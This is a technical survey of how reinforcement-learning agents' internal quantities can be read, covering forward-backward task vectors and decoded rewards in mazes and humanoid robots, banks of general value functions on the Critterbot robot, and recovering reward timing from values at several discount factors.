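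Choosing what $B$ receives as input limits what the decoded reward can depend on. In Ms. Pacman, $F$ received the screen's pixels and $B$ only the agent's position. The task vector can then represent rewards that depend on position in complicated ways, and the decoded reward is always a map of the maze that a person can look at. But this $B$ can't represent a reward that depends on anything else on the screen, such as where the monsters are.

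*A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) points out that the old problem of many rewards explaining the same behavior also makes task embeddings ambiguous. Reading the $z$ that an agent uses is therefore more reliable than inferring one from its behavior.

### The early tests

The 2021 experiments covered two mazes, a simulated robot arm and Ms. Pacman, with three training runs for each. In Ms. Pacman, the agent had to reach any of 148 positions on the screen without being caught. Performance across the experiments rose with the number of dimensions, and the best setting matched methods trained specifically to reach goals. In Ms. Pacman, the standard method, DQN, failed completely until Touati and Ollivier added hindsight experience replay, which relabels failed attempts with the goals they did reach. The forward-backward agent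 learned faster than DQN with hindsight experience replay.

A much broader comparison in 2023 tested forward-backward agents against ten kinds of successor features on 13 tasks, such as making a simulated cheetah run backwards, with three training datasets and ten runs of each setting. Forward-backward agents averaged 81% of the score that a conventional agent reached after training on the same data with the task's reward, and Laplacian features averaged 74%. They were the only two methods that consistently did well, though every environment was deterministic.

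One of its failures matters for anyone who wants readable features. In the maze, the agent's coordinates $(x,y)$ describe its position perfectly and are very easy to name. But although the unnamed features solved the task, successor features built on the coordinates can't reach a chosen spot, because a weighted sum of $x$ and $y$ can only reward going as far as possible in one direction.

Laplacian features did worse in a later comparison on OGBench, a set of navigation and manipulation tasks. *Sparse-TD-JEPA* (Nakshbandi, An and Du, 2026) reports an average success rate of 14.8% for them and 39.0% for forward-backward agents. The 2023 result seems to have depended on the kind of task.

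### Humanoid agents

*Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues, 2025) scales the method up to a simulated human body with 23 moving joints. Its agent, Meta Motivo, follows a task vector that can be computed from three kinds of instruction. For a reward, the vector is an average of $r(s)B(s)$; for a target pose, it is the $B$ of that pose; and for a recorded movement, it is the average of $B$ over the frames.

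Because the task vector is an average, a clip of someone walking and then waving has nearly the same task vector as a clip of waving and then walking. The decoded reward shows which poses are more common in the clip than in the training data, but not their order.

Tirinzoni and colleagues found that plain forward-backward training can collapse to a few policies when the data cover too little. In that case, two task vectors might decode into different pictures and still produce the same movements. Their remedy trains a second network, the discriminator, to tell the agent's states from those in a large collection of human motion capture. A separate critic $Q$ estimates how human-like the resulting behavior will be, and training adjusts the actor to maximize

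$$F(s,a,z)^\top z + \alpha\,Q(s,a,z)$$

They report results competitive with methods built for single tasks, and better than those of other unsupervised agents.

The second term is a complication for anyone decoding $z$. The decoded reward enters only through $F^\top z$, so the agent may avoid the pose with the highest decoded reward because people never stand like that. Because movements are continuous, no program can compare every possible action, so a separate actor network picks one. $F^\top z$ is then a critic's estimate. Changing $z$ after training would change what the body does, because the actor receives $z$ as an input, but changing $F$ would not.

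In *BFM-Zero*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) brought the approach to a real robot, the Unitree G1. Their actor's objective includes a third term, which penalizes movements that could damage the hardware. To prepare the actor for the real world, they varied friction, masses and sensor noise during training and gave it only what the robot can sense. In simulation with varied physics, this deployable version earned an average return of 221.9 on reward tasks, compared with 299.3 for an idealized version with full information and fixed physics. The two versions had similar errors in following recorded movements, at 1.10 and 1.07 respectively. In a second simulator, the deployable version's return on reward tasks was 207.3.

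In BFM-Zero, $F$ takes a full description of the body's state, 463 numbers that include quantities the robot can't observe. Its forecasts are therefore easy to compute in the simulator but not directly available on the robot. The state also has too many dimensions for the decoded reward to be drawn as a map, as it can be in a maze. One could instead sort recorded poses by decoded reward and look at the top and bottom of the list.

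Li and colleagues call their task space smooth, semantic and explainable. "Explainable" seems fair in one sense, since every $z$ stands for a known objective and an operator can specify tasks in a common format. Smoothness is harder to guarantee. Touati and Ollivier point out that the states an optimal agent visits can change abruptly as the reward changes. If one destination pays 1 and another's reward rises from just under 1 to just over it, the value hardly changes but the agent turns around. Two almost identical decoded pictures can therefore go with opposite routes. The extra terms in the humanoid's training may soften these jumps, but the mathematics does not rule them out.

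When an instruction doesn't work well enough, BFM-Zero can also search for a better $z$ by trying variations in the simulator. The search starts from the $B$ of the target pose and keeps variations that improve the score. Decoding the resulting vector may no longer give the target pose, because the search selected it for the behavior it produced rather than the reward it represents.

### Sharper pictures, or better behavior

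Many newer agents learn features differently but keep the same kind of task vector. *TD-JEPA* (2025) trains an encoder $\psi$ (here a feature vector, not successor features) to predict its own future outputs, then finds $z$ by linear regression of observed rewards on $\psi(s)$. The fitted values $\psi(s)^\top z$ are again a decoded reward, so $z$ can be read in the same way.

Nakshbandi and colleagues found that these pictures can be diffuse. When they drew the decoded reward for a four-legged robot in a maze, it was high across nearly the whole room that contained the goal. They attribute this to the reward being zero almost everywhere, which gives the regression little information and lets each of the 50 features pick up some accidental correlation. They rescaled the encoder's outputs to a fixed length and added a penalty on their absolute size. With the length fixed, the penalty is lowest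 when a few components are large and the rest are zero.

The decoded reward then peaked at the goal and decreased towards the edges of the room. Average success on OGBench rose from 38.0% to 48.4%, and average return on the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated walking, running and steering tasks, rose from 661 to 714. The mean score improved in all 13 groups of tasks.

The penalty probably does make the pictures better, but the evidence is weaker for goal tasks than for walking and running. For goal tasks, Nakshbandi and colleagues measured how closely the decoded reward tracked the straight-line distance to the goal. The true reward is zero until the robot arrives, so a perfect decoding would fit distance rather poorly. A closer fit shows that the picture points more clearly towards the goal, which may be what the agent needs, but not that the picture is more accurate. For the walking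 and running tasks, they compared the decoded reward with the real one, so the sparse encoder's advantage there is direct evidence of a more accurate picture. They leave interpreting individual components, which sparsity might make possible, to future work.

They also tested regularized latent dynamics prediction, which learns features by predicting several steps ahead in its own encoding. Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues had proposed it earlier in 2026 as a strong baseline. It averaged 610 on the control suite and 27.1% on OGBench, below the forward-backward agents (648 and 39.0%) and TD-JEPA. The same regression can decode its rewards, so this simpler way of learning features doesn't make the rewards harder to read, though it doesn't name the features either.

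The regression itself can be the weak point. Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, observe that least squares mostly fits the many ordinary states, and may assign a high decoded reward to a poor state and a low one to the goal. They prove a bound on the resulting loss:

$$V_r^{\pi_r} - V_r^{\pi_{\hat r}} \le \|\Delta M\|_1\,\|\Delta r\|_\infty$$

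$\Delta r$ is the error in the decoded reward $\hat r$, and $\Delta M$ is the difference between the visits of the best policy for $\hat r$ and those of the best policy for $r$. The loss is zero if either factor is zero. The agent can therefore behave optimally even when $\hat r$ is wrong, as long as it visits the same states as the best policy for $r$.

The method starts from the least-squares $z$ and adjusts it to widen the gap between states with high and low true rewards, while a second term keeps the decoded reward close to the original fit. For forward-backward agents, success rose from 77.5% to 88.8% in one medium-sized maze but fell from 51.5% to 45.7% in another set of large mazes. The reward decoded from the adjusted $z$ fits the true reward less closely, since least squares already had the smallest squared error. A reader should trust its ranking of the states more than the size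 of the differences between them.

Some goals can't be shown as a map of rewards. No fixed reward for each room can express "spend equal time in every room", because the goal concerns the whole pattern of visits, and how much another visit helps depends on the earlier ones. Tu and colleagues mention 2026 work that extends these agents to such general utility functions, which is the purpose of soft forward-backward representations. For these goals, a forecast of visits to each room would be more informative than a map of rewards.

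### Tests by intervention and on people

Tu and colleagues' method also serves as an intervention on $z$, because it leaves the networks and the policy unchanged. The change in success shows that the vector steers the agent. Touati and Ollivier's experiment with forbidden places comes closer to testing the interpretation of $z$. They subtracted particular places from $z$, knowing in advance what the change meant, and the agent's path bent around those places. But they gave only example paths and did not report how often a change in the decoded reward led to the matching change in route.

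None of the experiments described here showed people the decoded pictures. They scored agents on return or success, and the sparse encoder on statistical fit. A useful study would show one group the decoded reward and another group only the agent's past movements, then ask both which way the agent will turn at the next junction. It should include tasks like the ring with two hidden penalties, where the picture should help people predict the agent but mislead them about what its designers wanted. With a humanoid, it would also need tasks where the most rewarding pose is one that no human takes, because the picture leaves out the training term that keeps the agent away from that pose.

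## Banks of general value functions as a record of what an agent expects

A person defines a general value function by writing down a question about the future, which the agent then learns to answer. Its meaning is therefore set before training, whereas a task vector gets its meaning afterward, when someone decodes it into a reward. The agent's answers to many such questions form a running record of what it expects.

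### Four settings for each question

Sutton and colleagues define a general value function by its four question functions: a policy $\pi$, a cumulant $r$, a stopping rule $\gamma$ and a final payoff $z$. If the sum stops at time $T$, the return and its expected value are

$$G_t = \sum_{k=t+1}^{T} r(S_k) + z(S_T), \qquad q(s,a;\pi,\gamma,r,z) = \mathbb{E}\left[G_t \mid S_t = s,\ A_t = a,\ A_{t+1:T-1}\sim\pi,\ T\sim\gamma\right]$$

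Here $\gamma$ is a function of the state. When the agent arrives in state $S$, the sum stops with probability $1-\gamma(S)$. The agent continues, so the sums for other questions can stop at other points on the same trajectory.

| Question a robot might answer | Policy | Cumulant | Stop when | Final payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many steps until I hit something if I drive forward? | Always forward | 1 per step | Front proximity sensor passes a threshold | 0 |
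| How many steps do I need to come to a halt? | Always stop | 1 per step | Wheel speed falls below a threshold | 0 |
| How much light can I collect over the next ten steps or so? | Highest-valued action | Front light reading | 10% chance at each step | 0 |
| If I follow this wall to its end, will it be bright there? | Follow the wall | 0 | The wall ends | Light reading |

Later papers often use only three settings. *Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, uses a cumulant, a continuation function and a policy. These three are enough because a cumulant of $r + (1-\gamma)z$ has the same expected total as a cumulant of $r$ with a separate final payoff $z$.

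The English versions are less precise than the settings. In the first row, the exact question is how many steps will pass before an infrared reading exceeds a fixed number. A dark wall may reflect too little infrared to reach that number, so the robot could be touching the wall while the correct answer is still "many more steps".

### What limits the answer

The question functions determine the true answer. How close the agent can get to it depends on three answer functions: the features it receives as input, the policy it follows while learning, and a parameter $\lambda$ that controls how far back each new error corrects earlier predictions.

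In the robot experiment on time to obstacles, the only inputs were the action and which of 26 ranges the front sensor's reading fell in, so for a given action the robot had to give the same answer at every position within a range. If half of its visits to a range are 10 steps from the wall and half are 20 steps away, the best single answer is 15, which is wrong on every visit. If three quarters of the visits are at the nearer spot, the best answer becomes 12.5, even though the wall and the question are the same.

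### One robot, many learners

Sutton and colleagues built Horde, an architecture that learns the answers to many questions at once. Each question has its own independent learner, called a demon. A prediction demon forecasts what will happen under a given policy. A control demon's policy is to take whichever action its own estimate ranks highest, so it learns how to make its cumulant large. Prediction demons are easier to interpret because their questions stay the same throughout training, while a control demon's question changes as its policy changes.

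A robot can follow only one policy at a time, so most demons have to learn off-policy, from behavior that differs from the policy in their question. Suppose a robot keeps its current action with probability 0.6 at each step, and reaching the wall takes 50 steps of driving forward. Once it starts driving forward, the chance that it will continue for all 50 steps is about one in 74 billion. A demon that needed complete drives to the wall would have almost no data to learn from.

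Temporal-difference learning can use single steps instead, so every forward step updates the demon's prediction, whatever the robot does next. The same step can also update any other demon whose policy would have chosen that action, so many demons can learn from one stream of behavior, each answering a different question.

Older algorithms could become unstable when they learned off-policy from a limited set of features. Horde uses a newer algorithm that keeps a second set of weights to prevent this. The algorithm's computation per step grows only in proportion to the number of features. Sutton and colleagues ran thousands of demons in real time on laptop computers.

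### The Critterbot experiments

The tests took place in 2011 on the Critterbot, a comma-shaped robot with three wheels and sensors for light, heat, sound, magnetic fields and the state of its motors. The first two questions are in the first two rows of the table, and answering them might help keep a robot safe.

In the time-to-obstacle test, the robot repeatedly drove towards a wall, reversed and rested. The published plots cover three ranges of the front sensor, and in each the predictions are close to the number of steps the robot took. Each step lasted about 30 milliseconds.

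In the time-to-stop experiment, the robot alternated between spinning at full speed and resting, first on carpet, then suspended in the air, and finally on a wooden floor. The demon's prediction became accurate again after each change. But its only features were eight ranges of wheel speed, which carry no direct information about the floor. It could adapt only by relearning, so its first predictions on a new surface still reflected the old one.

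A third experiment trained eight control demons in parallel, each to maximize a different sensor reading. The robot turned left, turned right or stopped at random for 100,000 steps (nearly three hours). All eight demons learned to perform close to optimally. When the demon for the tail's proximity sensor took control, the robot turned clockwise and stopped where that reading was highest. The demon for wheel speed kept the robot spinning. Training a single demon while following its own policy took about 25,000 steps, so training all eight one after another would have taken about twice as long as training them together.

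The last demon learned to seek light. Sutton and colleagues recorded 61,200 steps of random driving, about eight and a half hours, in a pen with a bright lamp on one side. After the demon had trained on this recording twice, the robot, when started facing away from the lamp, typically turned around and drove straight to it. Over seven pairs of runs, its light readings were much higher than under random driving.

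### From a handful of questions to a thousand

Each of these experiments had its own features, learning settings and pattern of behavior, which would be impractical with hundreds of questions. *Scaling Life-long Off-policy Learning* (White, Modayil and Sutton, 2018) reports work from 2012 that used the same features and settings for every question. In an earlier experiment, a mobile robot had learned thousands of predictions at several time scales, but only about the policy it was following.

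The new bank had 795 questions, one for each combination of 53 sensors, five constant actions and three discount factors. One question, for example, was about a motor's future temperature readings if the robot kept turning clockwise. The robot ran for 7.3 hours. About every five seconds, it interrupted its random driving to take one of the five actions for five seconds. The researchers compared the predictions with what happened.

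They divided each squared error by the variance of the outcome, so a demon that always predicts the average outcome scores 1. The mean score over all questions ended below 1, and no demon's predictions diverged. Scoring below 1 is a modest standard, and the questions covered only the next reading with $\gamma = 0$ and about the next half second with $\gamma = 0.8$.

The tests took up half of the robot's time. Testing predictions about 1,000 policies once each, at 30 seconds per test, would take over eight hours. White and colleagues therefore replaced the tests with a measure that the robot can estimate while it learns, the mean squared projected Bellman error:

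$$\text{MSPBE} = \mathbb{E}[\delta x]^\top\,\mathbb{E}[x x^\top]^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[\delta x]$$

Here $x$ is the vector of input features, and $\delta$ is the temporal-difference error, the gap between a prediction and its target. This is the simplest version, with $\lambda = 0$. If $\delta$ tends to be positive whenever a certain feature is active, a higher weight on that feature would improve the prediction, and the measure is above zero. The measure is zero when no change to the weights would improve the prediction. The learning algorithm's second set of weights already approximates the last two factors, so the estimate takes little extra computation.

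To validate the measure on the robot, the researchers erased the learned weights of 265 demons after 40,000 steps. The estimate rose and fell much as the test error did. They then trained demons on 1,000 randomly generated policies during seven hours of random driving, without stopping to follow any of those policies. The estimated errors indicated that the demons were learning.

However, this measure leaves out whatever the features can't express. Suppose a demon has to predict whether the robot will touch a wall on the next step, which happens on 10% of steps, and its only input is a constant 1. Its best option is to always predict 0.1. Its errors and the measure then both average zero, even though the prediction is the same one step from the wall as in the middle of the pen.

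### The case for explicit meaning

Sutton and colleagues argue that value functions have "an explicit semantics", because experience determines whether an answer is right. If a demon predicts 20 steps to an obstacle, the robot can check by driving forward and counting, without a person labeling anything as a wall. White and colleagues consider it essential that predictions can be verified without human help, because nobody could check such a large bank by hand.

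This gives a reader more to rely on than learned features do, because two training runs of a prediction demon estimate the same quantity even if their networks differ.

But the bank doesn't explain the robot's behavior in the prediction experiments, because the robot followed a fixed routine or moved at random, and no action depended on a prediction demon's output. Sutton and colleagues acknowledge that they made only suggestive comments about how an agent could use such knowledge.

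### Low error for the wrong reason

In epistemology, a true belief usually needs justification to count as knowledge, which rules out lucky guesses. Kearney and Pilarski (2019), in *When is a Prediction Knowledge?*, treat a prediction's accuracy as its truth and ask what could justify the prediction. The obvious justification is a good track record.

They object with a version of the philosopher Alvin Goldman's barn problem. A traveler correctly identifies a real barn in a district full of fake barn fronts. Judging barns by their fronts is reliable across the whole country but unreliable in this district, and no fact determines which area we should use to measure reliability. A prediction's average error likewise depends on which states are included, and a robot can't test every state.

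Kearney and Pilarski illustrate the problem with two predictions of a robot arm's elbow angle. Both had the same question, with a horizon of about 2.5 seconds, and differed only in their features. One prediction rose and fell before the angle did. The other just followed the current angle, yet had lower error, both from moment to moment and over the whole trial.

Suppose a robot touches a wall for 10 steps in every 100, and two demons predict the next reading of its touch sensor. The tracking demon repeats the current reading. The anticipating demon predicts 0.8 when the next reading will be 1 and 0.2 when it will be 0.

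| | Answer just before contact (correct: 1) | Total absolute error per 100 steps | Total squared error per 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Anticipating | 0.8 | 20 | 4 |

The tracking demon's predictions are wrong only when contact begins or ends. It does better on both totals but gives no warning of a collision.

*What's a good prediction?* (Kearney, Koop and Pilarski, 2020) shows how such a mistake can spread. In a square Minecraft room, one demon learned to predict whether the agent would touch something if it reached out. Two more demons used this prediction as their cumulant to predict whether the agent could touch something after turning left or right. In one version, the first demon's features came from the agent's view and touch sensor, while in the other its only feature was a constant 1, so its prediction mostly repeated what the agent had just felt.

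Over 250,000 steps and 30 trials, the constant-feature demon had the lower error on an estimate closely related to the one White and colleagues used. But the demons that depended on it made very poor predictions, even though their own features were adequate. When the agent approached a wall and turned left, the "touch left" demon predicted a wall on the left as the agent turned away from the wall. The errors of this second layer were only slightly higher than in the working version, so the failure was hard to detect from them.

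### What the defenders can answer

One reply is to measure error at the moments that matter. On the step just before contact, the tracking demon above has an error of 1, while the anticipating demon's error is 0.2. Kearney and Pilarski are right that nothing in the world marks these steps as special, but readers can choose them to suit their purpose. Someone who wants a collision warning should check the error just before collisions rather than rely on a low overall average.

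Kearney and colleagues propose looking inside the learner as well. Their algorithm gives each feature its own step size, which shrinks as the feature's weight settles. They divide the size of the weight by the step size to get a score that is high for features that are both influential and stable. This score separated the tracking demons from the anticipating ones in both layers of the Minecraft experiment, where the error estimate had failed. But the test covered one simple room, in which the researchers already knew the right answers. The score also measures whether the features suit the question, not whether the question is useful for any decision.

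The defenders can also reply that a prediction can have a clear meaning without being useful. The question a tracking demon poses is clear, even though its answer is poor. The objection weakens the claim that accurate predictions amount to knowledge more than the claim that people can understand what the predictions are about.

### The same wall again

Kearney and Oxton (2019) challenge the claim about meaning in *Making Meaning*. They draw on the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who distinguished raw sensation, the relations between sensations, and general ideas that apply to particular cases. Someone who sees smoke in a forest may connect it with fire, but they need general ideas of a campfire and a wildfire to decide which one it is.

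They argue that a general value function relates sensations to one another but doesn't supply the general idea. The function averages over everything the agent has experienced in similar states, so a robot can predict a bump without being able to tell that this wall is the one it hit 10 steps ago and again 100 steps ago. Researchers use the term "abstraction gap" for the difficulty of getting from predictions to such concepts.

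A defender could reply that a collision warning doesn't require the idea of a particular wall. That seems right, but it means the word "wall" in a readout comes from the person who translated the settings into English. Kearney and Oxton themselves allow that models built from many predictions, which let an agent compare situations, might provide general ideas.

### Exact questions that are hard to phrase

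A person may be unable to interpret a prediction even when it is precisely defined. The Critterbot's magnetometer responded to computer servers in the next room, and its light sensors responded to daylight, lamps, people's shadows and reflections from the walls. "The discounted total of future magnetometer readings" describes exactly what is predicted, but a person who sees the prediction rise can't tell what is about to happen.

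Policies can be just as obscure. A person can picture "always drive forward", but in the test with 1,000 policies, White and colleagues generated each policy by assigning random numbers to 60 randomly chosen weights. A question then becomes "What will this sensor read if I follow random policy 617?" The answer is either true or false, but it can't be usefully translated into ordinary language. The number of answers is another obstacle, since 795 questions at ten steps per second can produce nearly 8,000 numbers every second.

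Questions about other predictions are further removed from experience. Sutton and colleagues suggest a first demon that learns "near an obstacle" as the chance of a high bump-sensor reading within a few seconds if the robot acts randomly. A second demon could predict whether the robot will be near an obstacle when it reaches the end of a wall, using the first demon's estimate as its final reward.

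Suppose the true chance of a bump there is 0.9, but the first demon estimates 0.3. If the second demon also outputs 0.3, its answer is exactly right, because its question is about the first demon's estimate. Checking the second demon alone would reveal no error, and a person who took its answer to be about obstacles would be badly misled. To trust an answer in such a chain, a reader has to check every prediction beneath it against sensor readings.

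### Remaining life and failure modes

In practical systems, engineers have usually chosen the questions by hand, as Kearney and Pilarski note of earlier work on bionic limbs and laser welding. *Self-Supervised Auxiliary Task Discovery for Stable Reinforcement Learning in Stock Trading* (2026) instead describes a learning process that generates and refines its own questions.

In *General Value Functions for Remaining Useful Life and Failure-Mode Prediction*, Yan, Sarabi and colleagues (2026) make predictions that a mechanic would understand. To predict how long a machine will last, they set the cumulant to 1 per operating cycle and stop at failure. Each type of failure has its own cumulant, which is 1 if the machine fails in that way and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, the predictions are the expected number of cycles left and the probability of each type of failure. There are no actions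 to choose, so the predictions describe how the machine will wear out.

They tested this on NASA's C-MAPSS benchmark of simulated jet engines. The comparison method trained the same kind of network directly on the known outcomes of complete run-to-failure records. In a second test, both methods received only short, anonymous fragments of the records. The table shows the average error in remaining life as a share of the engine's lifetime:

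| Engines | Complete records: value functions | Complete records: direct training | A tenth of the fragments: value functions | A tenth of the fragments: direct training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One operating condition, one fault | 0.224 | 0.283 | 0.228 | 0.410 |
| Six conditions, one fault | 0.218 | 0.223 | 0.257 | 0.633 |
| One condition, two faults | 0.212 | 0.287 | 0.248 | 0.653 |
| Six conditions, two faults | 0.201 | 0.218 | 0.244 | 0.618 |

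The advantage is largest with fragments because most of them end before the engine fails. Temporal-difference learning can use any pair of successive readings, but direct training needs fragments that include a failure, and in the third row it had only 14. Yan and colleagues warn that the results may be optimistic, because they picked each method's settings by its error on the test engines. An error of 0.2 is also large for planning maintenance, since it means 40 cycles on an engine that lasts 200.

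Discounting makes the outputs harder to read. In the engine tests, every output used a discount factor of 0.995. Suppose an engine has an even chance of failing after 50 cycles from fault A or after 250 cycles from fault B. Its expected remaining life is 150 cycles, but the discounted total is about 94. The researchers' formula for converting such totals back into cycles is exact only when the time of failure is certain, so here it gives 126 instead of 150.

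Discounting also distorts the scores for the two faults, because it gives more weight to the earlier failure. Scaled to add up to 1, the scores are 0.73 for A and 0.27 for B. A mechanic who took them for probabilities would think fault A nearly three times as likely as fault B. In a separate simulation, Yan and colleagues left these scores undiscounted, which avoids the problem.

C-MAPSS doesn't label which of the two faults an engine had, so the researchers sorted the engines into two groups by the similarity of their sensor records. An output for "fault 2" therefore estimates how likely an engine is to end up in the second group. Someone would still have to inspect the engines in that group to find out which part had failed.

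## Values at many discount factors, and recovering when an outcome is expected

An engine with an even chance of failing after 50 or 250 cycles had a discounted total of about 94, which was not enough to identify either failure time. Several totals of the same signal, each with a different discount factor, can sometimes recover the timing.

At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 0.81 on the next step and a reward of 1 two steps later both have a value of 0.81. At $\gamma = 0.5$, the immediate reward is still worth 0.81, but the delayed one is worth 0.25. A person who sees the values at both discounts can tell the two cases apart.

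### From a curve to a timetable

Let $m_k$ be the expected reward $k$ steps after the next one. For a given state and policy, the value is then a function of the discount factor:

$$V(\gamma) = \sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k m_k = m_0 + \gamma m_1 + \gamma^2 m_2 + \dots$$

If the rewards are bounded, the whole curve $V(\gamma)$ determines every expected reward $m_k$. At $\gamma = 0$ only the first term is left, so $V(0) = m_0$. Subtracting $m_0$ and dividing by $\gamma$ leaves $m_1 + \gamma m_2 + \dots$, which approaches $m_1$ as $\gamma$ shrinks to zero. Repeating this gives the remaining terms. With $\gamma = e^{-s}$, the curve is the discrete counterpart of a Laplace transform, which integrates a signal with exponentially decaying weights for each decay rate $s$, so recovering the expected rewards means inverting that transform.

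An agent stores values at only a few discounts, but three are enough if no reward can come after the third step. With discounts of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9,

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.7 & 0.49 \\ 1 & 0.8 & 0.64 \\ 1 & 0.9 & 0.81 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} m_0 \\ m_1 \\ m_2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} V(0.7) \\ V(0.8) \\ V(0.9) \end{pmatrix}$$

If a reward of 1 is certain to arrive on the third step, the values are 0.49, 0.64 and 0.81, and solving the system gives the right timetable, $(0, 0, 1)$.

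### What a 1% error does

Suppose the agent's estimate of $V(0.8)$ is 1% too high, at 0.6464, and the other two are exact. The solution changes completely:

| Discounts | Values | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.49, 0.64, 0.81 (exact) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.49, 0.6464, 0.81 | −0.40 | 1.02 | 0.36 |
| 0, 0.5, 0.9 | 0, 0.2525, 0.81 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

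In the second row, the agent appears to expect an immediate penalty and most of its reward on the second step. Between 0.7 and 0.9, $\gamma^2$ is almost a straight line, so only a slight bend in the curve distinguishes a reward on the third step from a mixture of outcomes on the first two. We can measure the bend by adding the outer values and subtracting twice the middle one. This gives 0.02 for the exact values and 0.0072 for the values with the error, so only 36% of the reward remains on the third step.

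The last row has the same 1% error in its middle value, but its discounts are farther apart and the timetable barely changes. Spreading the discounts therefore helps with near rewards, but no choice of discounts helps much with distant ones, because the values of a reward at $k$ and at $k+1$ differ by only $\gamma^k(1-\gamma)$. This difference can reach 0.25 for $k = 1$, but it never exceeds 0.018 for $k = 20$ or 0.0037 for $k = 100$, so a small error can hide it at every discount.

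Doubling a reward's delay from $k$ to $2k$ steps changes its value by up to 0.25, whatever $k$ is. A set of values can therefore separate 100 steps from 200 about as well as 10 from 20, but not 100 from 101.

Learned values are often off by more than 1%. Values at high discount factors carry most of the information about distant rewards, but they are also the hardest to learn because their training targets can vary more, as Romoff, Henderson and colleagues (2019) point out in *Separating value functions across time-scales*. Errors that differ between discount factors distort the recovered rewards, but an error that raises all the values by 1% is harmless because it only makes every recovered reward 1% too large.

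Outside knowledge can correct some of this error. If the signal counts events, no entry in the timetable can be negative. With that constraint, the closest fit to the faulty values in the second row is about $(0, 0.01, 0.99)$. The constraint works well there because the true timetable has a single event. If the true entries are instead 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the same 1% error in $V(0.8)$ gives a fit of about $(0.05, 0.94, 0)$, so an event that could come at any of the three steps looks almost certain to come at the second.

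The reader also has to know how many steps the rewards can span. If a single reward of 1 arrives on the fourth step, solving the three-step system gives rewards of $(0.50, -1.91, 2.40)$ for the first three steps, even when the values at all three discount factors are exact.

### Expected rewards are not courses of events

Suppose that in one game a coin appears on both the first and third steps or on neither, with equal probability. In another game, a coin appears on exactly one of those two steps, each equally likely. The timetable is $(0.5, 0, 0.5)$ in both games, so the values agree at every discount factor. However, a player who needs one coin to pay a toll can always pay it in the second game but has only an even chance of being able to in the first.

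Predicting the distribution of the discounted total, instead of its average, would distinguish these games. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the total is 0 or 1.81 in the first game and 1 or 0.81 in the second. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) describes an agent that learns such distributions at several discounts at once and combines them to approximate other ways of discounting.

### Nexting on a robot

Psychologists use "nexting" for the constant small predictions that people and animals make about what they will sense next. Modayil, White and Sutton (2011), in *Multi-timescale Nexting in a Reinforcement Learning Robot*, implemented a version of it on a robot called the Critterbot. The robot learned 2,160 predictions about its own behavior while following the walls of a two-meter pen, completing a loop about every 40 seconds. Of these predictions, 212 covered its 53 sensors at four discount factors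 (0, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.9875). At ten steps per second, these correspond to time scales of roughly 0.1, 0.5, 2 and 8 seconds. The other predictions covered 487 of the robot's 6,065 input features at the same four discount factors.

A laptop updated all the predictions in 55 milliseconds, well within the 100 available. Most of the learning took place in the first 30 minutes. The clearest example is the prediction for a light sensor that reached its maximum each time the robot passed a lamp. After 2.5 hours, the eight-second prediction rose and fell before the sensor's reading did.

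Modayil and colleagues also used the complete recording to compute the best predictions that the same features allowed. By the end, the robot's predictions were almost as accurate on average. Averages can miss temporary errors, though. When the robot stopped beside the lamp to cool its motors, its light predictions became poor for a while.

If the sensor will give one brief pulse, a reader can estimate roughly when it will come from two of these predictions, without solving a large system of equations. For a pulse $k$ steps away, the ratio of the values at discount factors 0.9875 and 0.95 is $(0.9875/0.95)^k$, whatever the size of the pulse. A ratio of about 2.2 means that $k = 20$, or two seconds, and a 1% error in the ratio shifts the estimate by about a quarter of a step. But if the pulse is equally likely to come in one second or in eight, the same calculation gives about 1.8 seconds,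 even though the pulse never comes at that time.

### A timeline with proportional blur

Tiganj, Gershman and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating scale-invariant future in continuous time*, start from the problem that a single discount factor favors one time scale. At $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent prefers \$1.20 after two steps to \$1 after one. But if the delays are 100 times longer, it prefers \$1 after 100 steps to \$30,000 after 200.

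They also give the example of very hot coffee, which would burn the drinker's mouth now but will be delicious in a few minutes. A single value has to average the burn and the pleasure, but a timeline can show both, so a person can decline the coffee if they have a train to catch or buy it if they have time to spare.

Their method inverts a Laplace transform of the past rather than a set of learned values. When a stimulus occurs, a group of memory units becomes active, and each unit fades at its own rate. Together, their activities form the Laplace transform of the stimulus's history. A second layer approximates the inverse by comparing units with similar rates, so its units respond one after another as the stimulus recedes into the past. When coffee arrives, the program associates it with the memory of paying about a minute earlier. The next time the agent pays, this association predicts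 coffee in about a minute.

The blur in this timeline grows in proportion to the delay. A whole number $k$, unrelated to the $k$ used for steps above, controls how sharp the inverse is. The formula for the units' responses gives a spread of about 56% of the delay when $k = 4$ and about 10% when $k = 100$. A larger $k$ requires a higher derivative with respect to the rate of fading, and higher derivatives magnify small errors, as the bend in the three-step curve did.

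Tiganj and colleagues demonstrate the method on simple simulated sequences with no policy to learn. Each point on the timeline averages over all the paths the agent has experienced, so evaluating a particular plan still requires a model of the environment. Learning the timeline can take much longer than temporal-difference learning because the agent has to experience every branch itself.

### Discounts in dopamine neurons

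Brief rises in dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, are thought to help animals update their predictions, much as the temporal-difference error does in an artificial agent. If every dopamine neuron used the same discount, together they would encode only one value, which would not show when a reward is expected. In 2024, *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* reported that the discount in rats differs across regions of the striatum, a deep brain structure that receives dopamine signals. The signals changed progressively faster, drew on a shorter history of rewards and discounted future rewards more steeply from the ventral to the dorsomedial to the dorsolateral striatum.

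*Topographic distinction in long-term value signals* describes two example neurons in the monkey midbrain. A discount factor of 0.66 best explained the responses of the ventromedial neuron, and a discount factor of 0 best explained those of the dorsolateral one. If both neurons encoded their values exactly, subtracting one value from the other would separate the next reward from all later ones, but it wouldn't show how the later rewards were spread over time.

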